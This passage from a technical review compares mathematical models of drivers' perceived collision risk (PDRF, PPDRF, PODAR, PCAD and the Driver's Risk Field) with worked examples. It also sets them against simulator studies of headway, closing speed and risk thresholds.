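With a prediction time of three seconds, the calculated risk falls between seconds one and two, even though the crash is getting closer. This happens because the subject vehicle's predicted position is by then beyond the car ahead, as though it had driven through it, so the outlines no longer overlap. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues recommend comparing several prediction times, though in their near-crash examples three seconds best matched the moment when the driver began to brake or swerve.

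The PDRF fails, as time to collision does, when both cars drive at 100 km/h only 10 m apart, because their relative velocity is zero and so the crash energy is zero. The Gaussian distribution allows for the chance that the car ahead will brake, but the formula multiplies that chance by the energy of a crash at the current relative velocity, not the one that braking would produce. The DRF, by contrast, has a height of 215 at that distance, nearly twice its value in the running example. Because the two models differ so much in this case, drivers' ratings of close following at equal speeds would be a strong test between them.

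For barriers, medians and other fixed objects, the PDRF has a simpler term:

$$R_{b,s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, k M_s v_b^2 \cdot \max\!\left(e^{-r/D},\, 0.001\right)$$

Here $v_b$ is the subject vehicle's speed towards the object, $r$ is its distance from the object, and $D$ is a constant that sets how fast the risk fades. The factor $k$ runs from 0 for an object that absorbs the whole impact to 1 for a rigid one; for a concrete barrier the researchers used 0.61, based on injury statistics. The exponential serves as a probability, but the researchers did not derive it from possible movements. The term applies only between the object and the centre of the lane. Because the term depends on $v_b$, the model assigns no risk to driving parallel to a barrier and very little to drifting towards it at 2 degrees. The total risk is the sum over all vehicles and objects, which assumes that the threats are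 independent.

The researchers tested whether the PDRF could detect impending crashes, not whether it matched the risk drivers feel. In 676 simulated cut-ins, 49 ended in a collision. The PDRF flagged all 49 without a false alarm, while a rule based on a time to collision below three seconds missed 24, all of them sideswipes. This is good evidence that movement in two dimensions matters, but the model benefited from a setting chosen for each type of simulation. The researchers set the spread of forward acceleration to 0.4 m/s² for the cut-ins and to 2 m/s² for a second set of simulations with hard braking. They warn that too large a spread can cause false warnings in cut-ins, and too small a spread can cause the model to miss dangerous braking.

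They also applied a version with many time steps to a car approaching the end of a lane. It gives the neighbouring vehicle 25 possible accelerations in each of four seconds, which makes 390,625 trajectories before impossible ones are removed. Among four plans for the subject vehicle, a measure based on time to collision ranked a lane change with gentle braking as the most dangerous. The PDRF ranked the lane change with hard braking as the most dangerous, because a crash would have been more violent. The consequence term could change the ranking only because the model keeps it separate from probability.

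### From actual to perceived risk

He and colleagues adapted the PDRF to predict perceived risk and called the result the PPDRF. They kept the structure but changed what goes into it:

$$R_{n,s}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} M_s \beta^2\, |\Delta v(t+\tau)|^2 \cdot \tilde{P}(n,s \mid t)$$

The tilde marks a probability as the driver estimates it. The model now assumes that both vehicles keep their present acceleration, except that the neighbouring vehicle's random acceleration varies around its present acceleration instead of around zero. The relative velocity is the one expected at time $t+\tau$. The model calculates the collision probability for prediction times of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 seconds and uses the time with the highest probability, which removes the false drop in the table above.

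Braking by the car ahead has a large effect in this version because it raises both the crash energy and the collision probability. If that car brakes at 2 m/s² in the running example, the predicted relative velocity after three seconds is 14.3 m/s instead of 8.3, and the crash energy triples to 39 kJ. The collision probability rises from 5% to 83% with the PDRF's standard spreads. The risk therefore increases from 0.7 to about 32 kJ before the braking has changed the gap or the closing speed.

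The spreads also change meaning, from how much vehicles' acceleration really varies in the PDRF to how much variation a driver expects in the PPDRF. A researcher can measure the first with an accelerometer but can find the second only by fitting the model to ratings. Nobody had done this before He and colleagues, who obtained 2.01 m/s² along the road and 0.02 m/s² across it. Taken literally, these values mean that drivers expect nearly three times the standard variation in braking and a tenth of the standard variation in swerving. But the ratings came from events in which vehicles merged and then braked at up to 8 m/s², so the values may reflect those events more than drivers' general beliefs.

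For stationary obstacles, the PPDRF uses the exponential term for fixed objects, with $D$ now varying between drivers, and includes no Gaussian accelerations or prediction of movement. As He and colleagues point out, the PPDRF they tested on stationary obstacles was in effect a different model from the one they tested on merging vehicles. Results for one are therefore weak evidence about the other.

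In their comparison of models, He and colleagues say the PPDRF uses every factor they list, including the subject vehicle's speed and curved lanes, but both of these claims need qualifying. The subject vehicle's speed has a separate effect only in the term for fixed objects. The term for moving vehicles uses it only to calculate relative velocity, so raising both cars' speeds by 30 km/h doesn't change that term. The same increase more than doubles the height of the DRF's field.

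The original PDRF assumes a straight road and a subject vehicle that does not accelerate in any direction. On a bend with a radius of 250 m, a car travelling at 100 km/h would be about 14 m from its predicted position after three seconds. The PPDRF can do much better because it can include the car's sideways acceleration, which is 3.1 m/s² here. Holding that acceleration constant reproduces the bend to within about 2 m over the same time. This only approximates a curve, and it lacks the DRF's asymmetry between the inner and outer sides.

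### Potential damage

Chen and colleagues argue that the safety field and the DRF each model the motion of only one of the two parties, and can therefore misjudge collisions that are still to come. Their Potential Damage Risk model, PODAR, predicts the paths of both for three seconds from their present acceleration and rate of turning. At each step it imagines that the two collide in their predicted states, calculates the damage $G$, and discounts it for the time $t$ and distance $d$ that still separate them:

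$$R_{PODAR} = \max_{t,n}\; G \cdot \omega_T(t) \cdot \omega_D(d), \qquad G = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_s + M_n)\, V|V|$$

The discounts $\omega_T$ and $\omega_D$ replace a probability. $\omega_D$ reduces damage to a half at a distance of 2.5 m and to a quarter at 7.5 m. $\omega_T$ reduces damage only beyond the time the subject vehicle needs for an emergency stop. The DRF and PDRF add threats together, but PODAR keeps only the worst combination of moment and object, on the reasoning that people attend to only a few things at once. PODAR would therefore assign no more risk to a driver surrounded by four equally close lorries than to a driver beside one.

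The velocity $V$ is 70% of the speed at which the two approach each other plus 30% of the sum of their own speeds. In the running example it is 20 m/s, of which the closing speed contributes less than 6. Raising both speeds by 30 km/h brings it to 25 m/s and increases the damage by 56%. PODAR therefore predicts, like the DRF, that people feel more at risk at the higher speeds, but it attributes the increase to a worse crash. Its masses are also partly psychological. Pedestrians and cyclists count for 50 times their real mass, so a 70 kg pedestrian has a mass of 3.5 tonnes in the model, almost twice that of a car. This corrects the PDRF's odd result for pedestrians, although the factor of 50 was chosen rather than measured.

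Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception*, replaced the discounts with exponential curves and fitted four parameters for each of the eight drivers in the DRF's obstacle experiment: how far ahead the driver looks, how strongly damage counts, and how fast it fades with time and with distance. The obstacles were identical and stationary and the car always drove at 25 m/s, so the 70:30 mixture could not affect how the obstacles ranked. The mass was also fixed. The fit can therefore show differences in how drivers discount distant threats, but it does not test how PODAR models consequence.

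The table shows how each factor enters the equations of the four models. It may include factors that no one has tested against what drivers feel.

| Factor | DRF | PDRF | PPDRF | PODAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative velocity | No | In energy and probability | In energy and probability | In damage and predicted paths |
| Acceleration | No | Random, usually around zero | Present acceleration of both vehicles | Present acceleration of both vehicles |
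| Own speed | Lengthens and raises the field | Only towards fixed objects | Only towards fixed objects | Adds to damage |
| Crash consequence | Fixed cost per object | Crash energy | Crash energy | Energy-like damage, weighted by type of road user |
| Motion uncertainty | Subject vehicle only | Neighbouring vehicle only | Neighbouring vehicle only, as the driver expects it | Only as a discount for time and distance |
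| Curved lanes | Field bends and widens | No | Approximately, through sideways acceleration | Through the rate of turning |

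## A model based on how hard a collision is to avoid

The Potential Collision Avoidance Difficulty (PCAD) model contains no collision probability. He and colleagues designed it for drivers who supervise Level 2 automation, and they followed Fuller in treating the feeling of risk as a sign of how difficult the driving task is. They measure difficulty as a change of velocity: how much the subject vehicle would have to alter its speed or direction, right now, to be off a collision course. In the version published in 2024, the model is

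$$R_{PCAD} = \|v_g\| \cdot \mathcal{W}$$

where $\|v_g\|$ is the size of that change in metres per second and $\mathcal{W}$ is a weight for speed and mass.

### Detecting a collision course

Two aircraft are on course to collide if each stays at the same bearing in the other's view. The same is true of vehicles on the road, so the model tests for looming in two steps.

The first step allows for the fact that cars have width. The model takes the two front corners of the subject vehicle and the two rear corners of the neighbouring vehicle, which makes four pairs. For each pair it calculates how fast the bearing from one corner to the other is turning:

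$$\dot\theta_{jk} = \frac{(p_{s,j} - p_{n,k}) \times (v_s - v_n)}{\|p_{s,j} - p_{n,k}\|^2}$$

Here $p_{s,j}$ and $p_{n,k}$ are the positions of the two corners, and the velocities now have a forward and a sideways part. If all four bearings turn the same way, the subject vehicle will pass to one side of the neighbouring vehicle. If some turn clockwise and others anticlockwise, a point between them keeps a constant bearing, and the cars are on course to touch there. The second step checks whether the distance between the vehicles' centres is shrinking. The neighbouring vehicle looms only if it meets both conditions.

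### The shortest way to a safe velocity

The next step is to ask which velocities would have been safe. Each velocity the subject vehicle could have is a point on a plane, with forward speed on one axis and sideways speed on the other. The safe set $V$ contains every point at which the neighbouring vehicle would not loom, given its present velocity. The difficulty is the distance from the subject vehicle's velocity to the nearest point of that set:

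$$\|v_g\| = \min_{v \in V} \|v - v_s\|$$

If the present velocity is safe, the difficulty is zero. He and colleagues find the nearest point by searching a grid, but for two cars of equal width $W$ directly in line, the point can be derived by hand from the definitions.

Suppose the subject vehicle closes in at $\Delta v$ and also moves sideways at speed $u$. The corners of the two cars are offset sideways by zero or by one car width. Putting these offsets into the formula for the bearing rates gives opposite signs only if $g\,|u| < W\,\Delta v$. The velocity is therefore safe once

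$$|u| \geq \frac{W\,\Delta v}{g} = \frac{W}{TTC}$$

In other words, the car has to move sideways by at least its own width before it reaches the car ahead. On the plane of velocities, this condition draws two straight lines that spread out from the point where both cars have the same velocity. The shortest distance from the present velocity to either line is

$$\|v_g\| = \frac{\Delta v\, W}{\sqrt{g^2 + W^2}} = \frac{8.33 \cdot 1.8}{\sqrt{30^2 + 1.8^2}} \approx 0.50 \text{ m/s}$$

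for the running example. Nearly all of this change is sideways, with only 0.03 m/s of slowing down. Avoiding the collision by braking alone would take 8.3 m/s. A simple check confirms the result: 0.5 m/s for 3.6 seconds is 1.8 m, exactly one car width.

Because a car is narrow compared with most gaps, the core of PCAD for a car following another in its lane is very close to $W/TTC$, the width of a car multiplied by inverse time to collision. Over the two seconds of the example, it rises from 0.50 to 0.69 and then 1.11 m/s. Required deceleration grows by the same proportion here, but doubling the closing speed doubles the PCAD value and quadruples the required deceleration. Just before contact, inverse time to collision grows without limit, whereas the PCAD value rises only to the closing speed, since matching the other car's speed always avoids the crash.

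Ratings that follow inverse time to collision when one car follows another would therefore support the core of PCAD and the much simpler $1/TTC$ equally well. To provide evidence for PCAD over $1/TTC$, an experiment must vary something that only PCAD includes, such as the width of the vehicle ahead or its movement across the road. For instance, a lorry 2.5 m wide raises the value in the example from 0.50 to 0.60 m/s, because the subject vehicle has to move further to clear it.

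Unlike the DRF, the core also depends on the other vehicle's speed. If the car 30 m ahead were stationary, the difficulty would be 1.7 m/s instead of 0.50 m/s.

### Movement across the road

The two-dimensional calculation matters most for a car in the next lane. Suppose the car travelling at 70 km/h is 30 m ahead in that lane, with a lateral gap of 1.7 m between its near side and the subject vehicle's side. As long as it stays in its lane, all four bearings turn the same way and the difficulty is zero. If it moves across at 1 m/s, it will be in the subject vehicle's path 3.6 seconds later, and the difficulty is 0.47 m/s, nearly as high as for a car already in the lane. The DRF can't distinguish a car that stays in the next lane from one that is moving across, and time to collision in its simple form covers only cars in the same lane.

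Because the model compares only the facing corners, it can miss a collision. If the other car drifts across at 0.4 m/s, it will have moved 1.4 m by the time the subject vehicle's front reaches its rear. That is less than the 1.7 m available, so the model finds no collision course. But the subject vehicle needs another 1.2 seconds to get past, and by then the other car has drifted 1.9 m, so the cars scrape sides even though the model's output is zero. He and colleagues recommend comparing all four corners of each vehicle where computing power allows, which makes 16 pairs and would catch this case. They used four pairs because their data contained only obstacles and merging cars in front of the subject vehicle.

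### Velocities as a driver might perceive them

So far the calculation uses actual velocities. If both cars travel at 100 km/h only 10 m apart, it gives zero, just as time to collision and the PDRF do. He and colleagues therefore replace each vehicle's velocity with a perceived velocity:

$$v'_i = v_i + a_i\, t_{i,a} + \Delta v_{i,u}$$

The index $i$ stands for the subject or neighbouring vehicle. The second term is the vehicle's current acceleration $a_i$ multiplied by an anticipation time $t_{i,a}$, and the third represents motion uncertainty. The model then uses these perceived velocities to find the safe set and the shortest distance to it.

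The acceleration term represents a driver who sees brake lights and treats the car ahead as already slower than it is. With an anticipation time of one second, if the car ahead braked at 2 m/s², the perceived closing speed would rise from 8.3 to 10.3 m/s and the difficulty from 0.50 to 0.62 m/s. When the subject vehicle brakes, the term lowers its perceived speed, so the calculated risk can drop while the gap is still shrinking.

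He and colleagues have some reason to include acceleration, since they cite a model of collision avoidance that became 20% more accurate when it accounted for other vehicles' acceleration. But the size of acceleration's effect in PCAD depends on the anticipation time, which has to be estimated by fitting the model to ratings. In the merging events, the fitted time for the neighbouring vehicle was 0.01 seconds, so even braking at 8 m/s² would change its perceived velocity by less than 0.1 m/s. When He and colleagues refitted the model to parts of their later online ratings, they got values between 0.12 and 0.99 seconds. PCAD can represent a driver who reacts to braking before the closing speed changes, but these fits do not establish how strongly drivers react this way.

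### Uncertainty in one direction

The uncertainty term accounts for the chance that the neighbouring car brakes or swerves, or that the subject vehicle does not hold its speed and line exactly. He and colleagues assume that each vehicle has a random acceleration for a short time, which adds a random velocity with a Gaussian distribution. They cut the distribution off at velocities a car could not plausibly gain, such as 8.5 m/s to either side.

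Each vehicle's random extra velocity could point anywhere, but the model counts only the direction towards the other vehicle's centre. This direction shrinks the distance fastest and leaves the bearing between the centres unchanged, so the added motion does not carry one vehicle past the other. The size of the extra velocity is the average over the part of the distribution that points this way. For cars in line, it is about 0.8 times the spread of the distribution along the road.

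With the spreads fitted to the merging events, the term adds 3.4 m/s for the neighbouring vehicle and 0.6 m/s for the subject vehicle. The model therefore treats the two cars as closing about 4 m/s faster than they are:

| Situation, with the subject vehicle at 100 km/h | Difficulty from actual velocities | Difficulty with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Car 30 m ahead in the same lane, at 70 km/h | 0.50 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
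| Car 10 m ahead in the same lane, at 100 km/h | 0 | 0.72 m/s |
| Car 30 m ahead in the next lane, at 70 km/h, keeping its lane | 0 | 0 |
| The same car, moving across at 1 m/s | 0.47 m/s | 0.70 m/s |

With this term, following a car at 10 m with no difference in speed is about as risky in the model as approaching a slower car from 30 m (second row). The model also assigns some risk to a car ahead that is pulling away at less than about 4 m/s.

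The third row is less satisfactory because the difficulty stays at zero as the gap closes, at least with the four facing corners. He and colleagues motivate the term with a driver who passes a car in the next lane and shifts away from it in case it swerves. But in this example the line between the cars points almost straight ahead, so only 0.4 m/s of the extra velocity is sideways. That would bring the cars about 1 m closer by the time they draw level, which is less than the 1.7 m between them.

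The model assumes that uncertainty affects drivers' perceived risk only by increasing it, which is a claim about psychology. In their 2023 preprint, He and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can also make a situation safer, for example if the car ahead changes lanes and clears the way. They leave this out because they think drivers typically take uncertainty as a danger. That may well be true of a sudden cut-in, but it seems less certain when the car ahead is signalling to leave the lane, since the driver behind may feel relieved before it moves.

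There is also a problem of interpretation. For cars in line, the uncertainty term turns the core of the model into approximately

$$\|v_g\| \approx W\left(\frac{\Delta v}{g} + \frac{c}{g}\right)$$

where $c$ is the added closing speed, here about 4 m/s. The first part is inverse time to collision. The second depends only on the gap. Anything that makes people dislike short gaps would therefore lead to a large fitted value of $c$, whether they are thinking about what the other driver might do or simply find it unpleasant to be close. A model with this term can fit ratings better than one without it, and that would still be weak evidence that uncertainty is what people respond to. A direct test would keep the gap and both speeds the same and change only how predictable the other vehicle is.

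### The weight for speed and mass

The last step multiplies the difficulty by a weight:

$$\mathcal{W} = \beta \left(\frac{v_s}{v_{ref}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\beta$ is the mass ratio from the PDRF, which increases with the neighbouring vehicle's mass. The reference speed $v_{ref}$ can be the speed limit, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the subject vehicle's speed affects the weight. If both cars in the example travel 30 km/h faster, the gap and closing speed stay the same, so the weight changes but the difficulty doesn't. With the exponent of 0.52 fitted to the merging events, the predicted risk rises by 15%, much less than in the DRF or PODAR. It would rise by 30% with an exponent of 1 and by 69% with an exponent of 2. The fit provides little evidence about which exponent is right, because the subject vehicle's speed hardly varied in those events.

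If $v_{ref}$ is always the local speed limit, a driver at the limit has a speed factor of 1 both in a town and on a motorway. The model would then depend on speed relative to the limit rather than absolute speed.

He and colleagues explain the weight by the severity of a crash, although only the preprint, not the final version, lists this among its assumptions. The power function itself comes from a review of speed and crashes by Finch and colleagues (1994), which was largely about how often crashes happen. Taylor, Lynam and Baruya (2000), in *The effects of drivers’ speed on the frequency of road accidents*, summarise the review's result as a 5% change in injury accidents for each 1 mile per hour change in average speed. In their own study of more than 300 stretches of road, the figure was between 2% and 7%, and on urban roads the number of accidents rose with roughly the square of the average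 speed.

Severity also rises with speed, and this effect can be separated from the effect on crash frequency. In a widely used power model, a 1% increase in average speed leads to about 2% more injury crashes and 4% more fatal ones, according to RoadSafe's summary of *Speed and Crash Risk*, a report by the International Transport Forum. The share of injury crashes that are fatal therefore rises by about 2%. Frequency and severity would thus each justify an exponent of about 2, well above the fitted 0.52. But these figures describe actual risk on whole roads and don't measure how much more risk a driver feels at a higher speed.

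It is also unclear whether the power function describes the crashes best. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, a re-analysis found that an exponential function fits better. *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* gives the two functions as $Cv^{\beta}$ and $Ce^{\beta v}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, not the mass ratio. The choice matters for PCAD at low speeds. A power function is zero when the subject vehicle is stationary, so PCAD would predict that a driver waiting at the end of a queue feels no risk from a car approaching at 100 km/h. An exponential weight would avoid this.

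The mass ratio is 0.5 for two equal cars and 0.91 when a 1.5-tonne car approaches a 15-tonne lorry. The higher ratio and the lorry's greater width together slightly more than double the predicted risk. The ratio works badly for pedestrians. At the same closing speed, a 70 kg pedestrian half a metre wide would produce about 6% of the predicted risk that a car does. The PDRF has the same fault to a greater degree.

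No one has tested the mass ratio against data. Each of the two datasets contained only one type of vehicle or obstacle, so He and colleagues set the ratio to 1, and their later description of the model omits it. In practice, PCAD accounts for the consequences of a crash only through the subject vehicle's speed, and it assigns the same risk to a lorry and an equally wide pile of cardboard boxes.

### Bends, barriers and other traffic

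PCAD's looming test is directly valid only when the subject vehicle travels in a straight line, although He and colleagues list the model as usable on curved lanes. On the bend with a radius of 250 m, the car 30 m ahead is 1.8 m to the side and points about 7 degrees further into the bend. If the test extends both velocities in straight lines, the cars miss each other by a wide margin and the difficulty is zero, even though the subject vehicle is closing in at 30 km/h in the same lane.

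He and colleagues say the theory still holds on curves "based on a conformal mapping", a transformation that changes shapes but preserves angles. For a circular bend, such a mapping exists and turns the curved lanes into straight ones. With the lanes straightened, the difficulty returns to about 0.5 m/s. This agrees with what the driver sees, because the subject vehicle is also turning and the car ahead stays almost fixed in the windscreen as it appears to grow. The argument is geometrically sound for a steady bend, but they do not write out the mapping, and they list driving through curves among the situations that still need data.

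Another limit is that the model treats a metre per second of steering and a metre per second of braking as equally hard, although He and colleagues recognise that drivers weigh them differently depending on experience and the situation. This decides the result in the running example, because the model always rates 0.5 m/s sideways as easier than 8.3 m/s of braking. It does not account for whether the car has room to move sideways.

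The published model handles one neighbouring vehicle at a time. For several vehicles, He and colleagues suggest finding the velocities that are safe with respect to all of them and measuring the distance to that smaller set. A driver with cars on both sides has fewer ways to avoid a collision and should feel more at risk. This extension would capture that effect, which PODAR cannot represent because it keeps only the worst threat.

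The model would handle fixed objects poorly, though. The safe set has no time limit, so any sideways velocity that leads into a barrier counts as unsafe, however far away the barrier is. On a road with barriers on both sides, the only escape left is to slow to the speed of the car ahead. The difficulty is then 8.3 m/s whether the gap is 30 m or 300 m, because the gap enters the model only through the sideways escape. An extension to barriers would therefore need some limit on how far ahead a collision counts, or a measure such as required deceleration that includes the time available.

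PCAD also includes only the demands of the task, whereas Fuller compares them with the driver's capability. A required velocity change of 0.5 m/s counts as the same demand on dry asphalt and on ice, and for a rested driver and a tired one. The model could represent some of these differences as larger uncertainty about the subject vehicle's own control, but its parameters would have to be fitted to each group or condition, because its equations don't relate the required change to the largest change the driver or car could manage.

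## Experiments that vary one factor at a time

A formula that combines six quantities can fit a set of ratings even if drivers respond to only two of those quantities. To find out which ones matter to drivers, experimenters have to change one and hold the others fixed. Most use driving simulators, where the computer can keep a gap or a speed constant for minutes at a time.

### Closing speed

Much of the interest in looming goes back to the psychologist David Lee (1976). From the visual information available to a driver closing in on another car, Lee calculated that a safe time headway depends on speed, braking power and visibility, and should generally be longer than two seconds. He worked with a computer model and not with drivers' ratings, so his analysis leaves open what drivers feel.

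Kiefer, LeBlanc and Flannagan (2005) studied last-moment braking. He et al. treat the shortest time to collision during such braking as a sign of the driver's threshold of perceived risk. This seems doubtful, because a driver who brakes as late as possible does so when they think stopping is about to become impossible, and they may have felt at risk well before then.

Kondoh, Yamamura and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of Visual Cues and Quantification of Drivers' Perception of Proximity Risk*, collected judgements of risk instead. In a simulator at Nissan's research centre, drivers judged the risk from a car ahead at different gaps and closing speeds. They used magnitude estimation, a method in which people give numbers in proportion to the strength of what they perceive, so something twice as risky gets twice the number. Both time headway and time to collision strongly affected the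 numbers, and a sum of the two inverses described them:

$$RF = \frac{a}{THW} + \frac{b}{TTC} = \frac{a\,v_s + b\,\Delta v}{g}$$

$RF$ stands for risk feeling, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The right-hand side follows from the definitions of headway and time to collision. The formula is a weighted sum of the subject vehicle's speed and the closing speed, divided by the gap. In the running example, the subject vehicle approaches at 100 km/h and the car 30 m ahead travels at 70 km/h, so the subject vehicle's speed would contribute 77% of the total if the weights were equal.

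Inverse time to collision and required deceleration rise together in the running example but respond differently to a change in closing speed, so an experiment has to vary closing speed to tell them apart. Kondoh (2019), in *Development of Individually Tailored Risk Feeling Formula*, reports that drivers' estimates rose in a straight line with inverse time to collision, and also with inverse headway. The straight-line relationship favours inverse time to collision over required deceleration as a measure of danger.

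It does less to separate Kondoh's formula from the Potential Collision Avoidance Difficulty model (PCAD). For a car directly ahead, Kondoh's formula and the core of PCAD both add a speed to the closing speed and divide the sum by the gap. In PCAD, the added speed represents motion uncertainty and was about 4 m/s in the fit to merging events. In Kondoh's formula, it is the subject vehicle's own speed multiplied by $a/b$. At 100 km/h, the two sums are the same for any gap and closing speed if $a$ is 0.14 times $b$, so an experimenter would have to vary the subject vehicle's speed to tell the models apart.

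Kondoh found no large differences in how drivers perceived closing speed, but clear differences in when they braked. Tailoring the formula to each driver made it better at distinguishing moments when drivers released the accelerator from those when they pressed the brake, both in a simulator and in recordings of everyday driving. This check tests the formula against pedal use rather than risk ratings. It relies on the plausible assumption that drivers feel more risk when they brake than when they release the accelerator. Yamamura, Kuge and colleagues (2008), in *Research on Quantification of Drivers' Risk Feelings while Car-Following*, relied on a similar assumption when they used time to collision as an index of risk feelings in recordings from an American study of 100 cars.

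Time to collision may hardly matter to some drivers. *Prefered time headway in car-following and individual differences in perceptual-motor skills* reports a simulator test of 18 people in which time to collision strongly affected the braking of those who liked to follow closely, but hardly affected the braking of those who preferred a longer headway. The drivers who preferred a longer headway also steered less accurately on a winding road and were worse at keeping a constant distance. They may have chosen a longer headway because they knew they needed more room.

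### When the car ahead brakes

If the car ahead in the running example begins to brake at 2 m/s², risk jumps at once in the PPDRF, the version of the Probabilistic Driving Risk Field adapted to perceived risk. Inverse time to collision does not jump, but one second later it is 0.50 per second, compared with 0.38 if the car had not braked. The two measures therefore differ on whether drivers perceive deceleration itself or only its effect on the gap and the closing speed.

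*Direct Evidence of the Inverse of TTC Hypothesis for Driver's Perception* (Kondoh, Furuyama and colleagues, 2014) compared two kinds of approach to a lead car in a simulator. In one, the distance to the lead car shrank at a constant relative velocity, and in the other the lead car decelerated at a constant rate relative to the driver's car. Drivers' judgements of closeness followed inverse time to collision in both, which suggests that they did not sense the deceleration separately, or at least did not use it. But drivers could judge closeness the same way in both approaches and still be more afraid when the lead car is braking.

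Kondoh's thesis adds a measurement of when drivers notice that the car ahead has started to slow down. This also depended on inverse time to collision, with little difference between drivers. The finding has an awkward consequence for people who keep their distance. If both cars start at the same speed and the one ahead brakes with deceleration $d$, then after a short time $t$

$$\frac{1}{TTC} \approx \frac{d\,t}{g}$$

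A driver 60 m behind therefore needs about twice as long to notice the braking as a driver 30 m behind, although the more distant driver also has more room to respond.

In *Effects of Time-Gap Settings of Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, Wada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) studied how the headway that adaptive cruise control is set to keep affects the driver's feeling of risk. They measured felt risk while the vehicle ahead decelerated, in field experiments rather than a simulator, and they too modelled it with inverse time to collision.

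These results agree, but they do not show how much drivers rely on brake lights. The fits of PCAD do not show this either, because they gave very different anticipation times. A brake light comes on before the image of the car ahead begins to grow, but it does not show how hard the car is braking. An experimenter could isolate the light's effect by showing drivers the same gap and closing speed with the lights on and off.

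### Following at a constant distance

If drivers feel more at risk at short distances even when both cars travel at the same speed, closing speed cannot be the reason.

*Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) describes an experiment that varied only headway, which Lewis-Evans published with de Waard and Brookhuis in 2010. Forty drivers followed a car in a simulator at 50 km/h. The computer controlled the speed and held the headway at one of eight values from 0.5 to 4.0 seconds, in random order, so the drivers only had to steer. After about three minutes at each headway, they rated their risk from 1 ("no risk") to 7 ("maximum risk"). Average ratings stayed below 2 at headways longer than about two seconds and rose at shorter ones.

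The rise in perceived risk at short headways is strong evidence against the PPDRF, which assigns no risk when both vehicles travel at the same steady speed, even at a headway of half a second, when the gap is 7 m. The Driver's Risk Field (DRF) matches the rise much better, because its field ended at a headway of three seconds in the test-track fit and rises steeply at shorter headways.

Lewis-Evans points out that following at 0.5 seconds was objectively no harder than following at 4 seconds, since the computer kept the distance. Yet ratings of difficulty and effort rose along with ratings of risk. The drivers were probably responding to something they had learned about short gaps on real roads. This may be motion uncertainty, because the car ahead could have braked, although it never did. The experiment did not vary how predictable that car was, so it cannot separate the effect of uncertainty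 from a dislike of being close.

Driving experience had no detectable effect on the ratings, which were similar for the 17 people who had driven less than 10,000 km in their lives and the 23 who had driven more. Lewis-Evans also had everyone drive on the left, which is unfamiliar to Dutch drivers, and expected this to raise their ratings, but felt risk was slightly higher on the right, by 0.2 points.

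### A threshold or a smooth curve

Lewis-Evans takes the flat stretch followed by a climb as evidence that drivers feel risk only beyond a threshold, as Näätänen and Summala's theory requires. But Kondoh's formula predicts nearly the same shape without a threshold. As headway shortens from 4.0 to 2.5 seconds, inverse headway rises only from 0.25 to 0.40. As headway shortens from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds, it rises from 0.5 to 2.0, an increase ten times as large.

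The regressions allow a rough check of whether felt risk follows a smooth curve. On the right-hand side of the road, a straight line accounted for 33% of the variation in felt risk across the four shortest headways and 3% across the four longest. If felt risk followed inverse headway exactly, and individual ratings scattered equally at all headways, the second figure should be about 1%. The rise at long headways was therefore small, but no smaller than a smooth curve would produce.

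Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014), in *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, repeated the experiment with 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. They found the same pattern at all three speeds, with ratings starting to rise between headways of 2.0 and 1.5 seconds. At the longest headway, 4 seconds, 18 to 24 of the 33 participants reported no risk, depending on the speed. Siebert and colleagues count this as evidence for the theory that people normally feel no risk. However, the other 9 to 15 reported some risk even while following a steadily moving car at a generous distance, though being asked about risk may have prompted some of these answers.

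The more telling result concerns speed. At a headway of 4 seconds, the average rating was 1.64 at 50 km/h, 1.45 at 100 km/h and 1.76 at 150 km/h. Tripling the speed barely changed how much risk people felt, provided that the gap tripled with it. The models make quite different predictions for this experiment:

| Model | Headway halved from 2 s to 1 s | Both speeds tripled, headway kept at 2 s |
|---|---|---|
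| Kondoh's formula | Risk doubles | No change |
| DRF, height of the field at the car ahead | Quadruples | Nine times as high |
| PPDRF | Stays at zero | Stays at zero |
| PCAD, with the values fitted to merging events | Doubles | Falls by about 40% |
| Drivers' ratings | Rise | Change little |

The DRF predicts the ninefold increase because its height grows with the square of speed at a constant headway. In PCAD, tripling the gap cuts the difficulty to a third, and the weight for speed offsets only part of that reduction. If the exponent in that weight were 1 instead of 0.52, the two effects would cancel and PCAD would match the ratings. Kondoh's formula matches both columns with fewer assumptions, but it applies only to a car straight ahead.

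Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, located the threshold more precisely. The simulator changed the headway in steps of 0.5 and then 0.1 seconds, and 18 people reported when the distance began or ceased to feel risky. The average threshold was 1.91 seconds (26 metres) at 50 km/h, 1.93 seconds (54 metres) at 100 km/h and 1.82 seconds (76 metres) at 150 km/h. People with a long threshold at one speed also tended to have a long one at the others, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.90.

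This method can locate a threshold but cannot show that one exists, because a person who can only answer "risky" or "not risky" has to switch somewhere, even if the feeling grows smoothly. The switching point also depended on the direction of change. When the gap was shrinking, people started calling it risky at a longer headway than when they started calling a growing gap safe. None of the formulas can reproduce this, because they use only the present situation and not what led up to it. The participants may have been comparing each distance with the ones they had just seen, or they may have answered early in both directions.

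A second group of 20 people judged comfort instead of risk. Their average comfort thresholds were between 1.65 and 1.71 seconds, slightly shorter than the risk thresholds. Siebert and colleagues had expected comfort to disappear at a longer headway than the one at which risk begins. Using separate groups avoids the problem that someone who rates both risk and comfort may give matching answers. In Lewis-Evans's experiments, the same people rated risk, difficulty and effort, and the correlations between these ratings were often above 0.7.

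The thresholds did not differ significantly between people who controlled the distance and people who didn't, so a driver's own following distance may be a fair guide to what they will accept from a car that keeps its distance automatically. But the threshold varies a great deal between people. The average was 1.93 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds. Assuming a normal distribution, a headway of 2 seconds would feel too risky to about 45% of people, and a headway of 2.5 seconds to about 15%.

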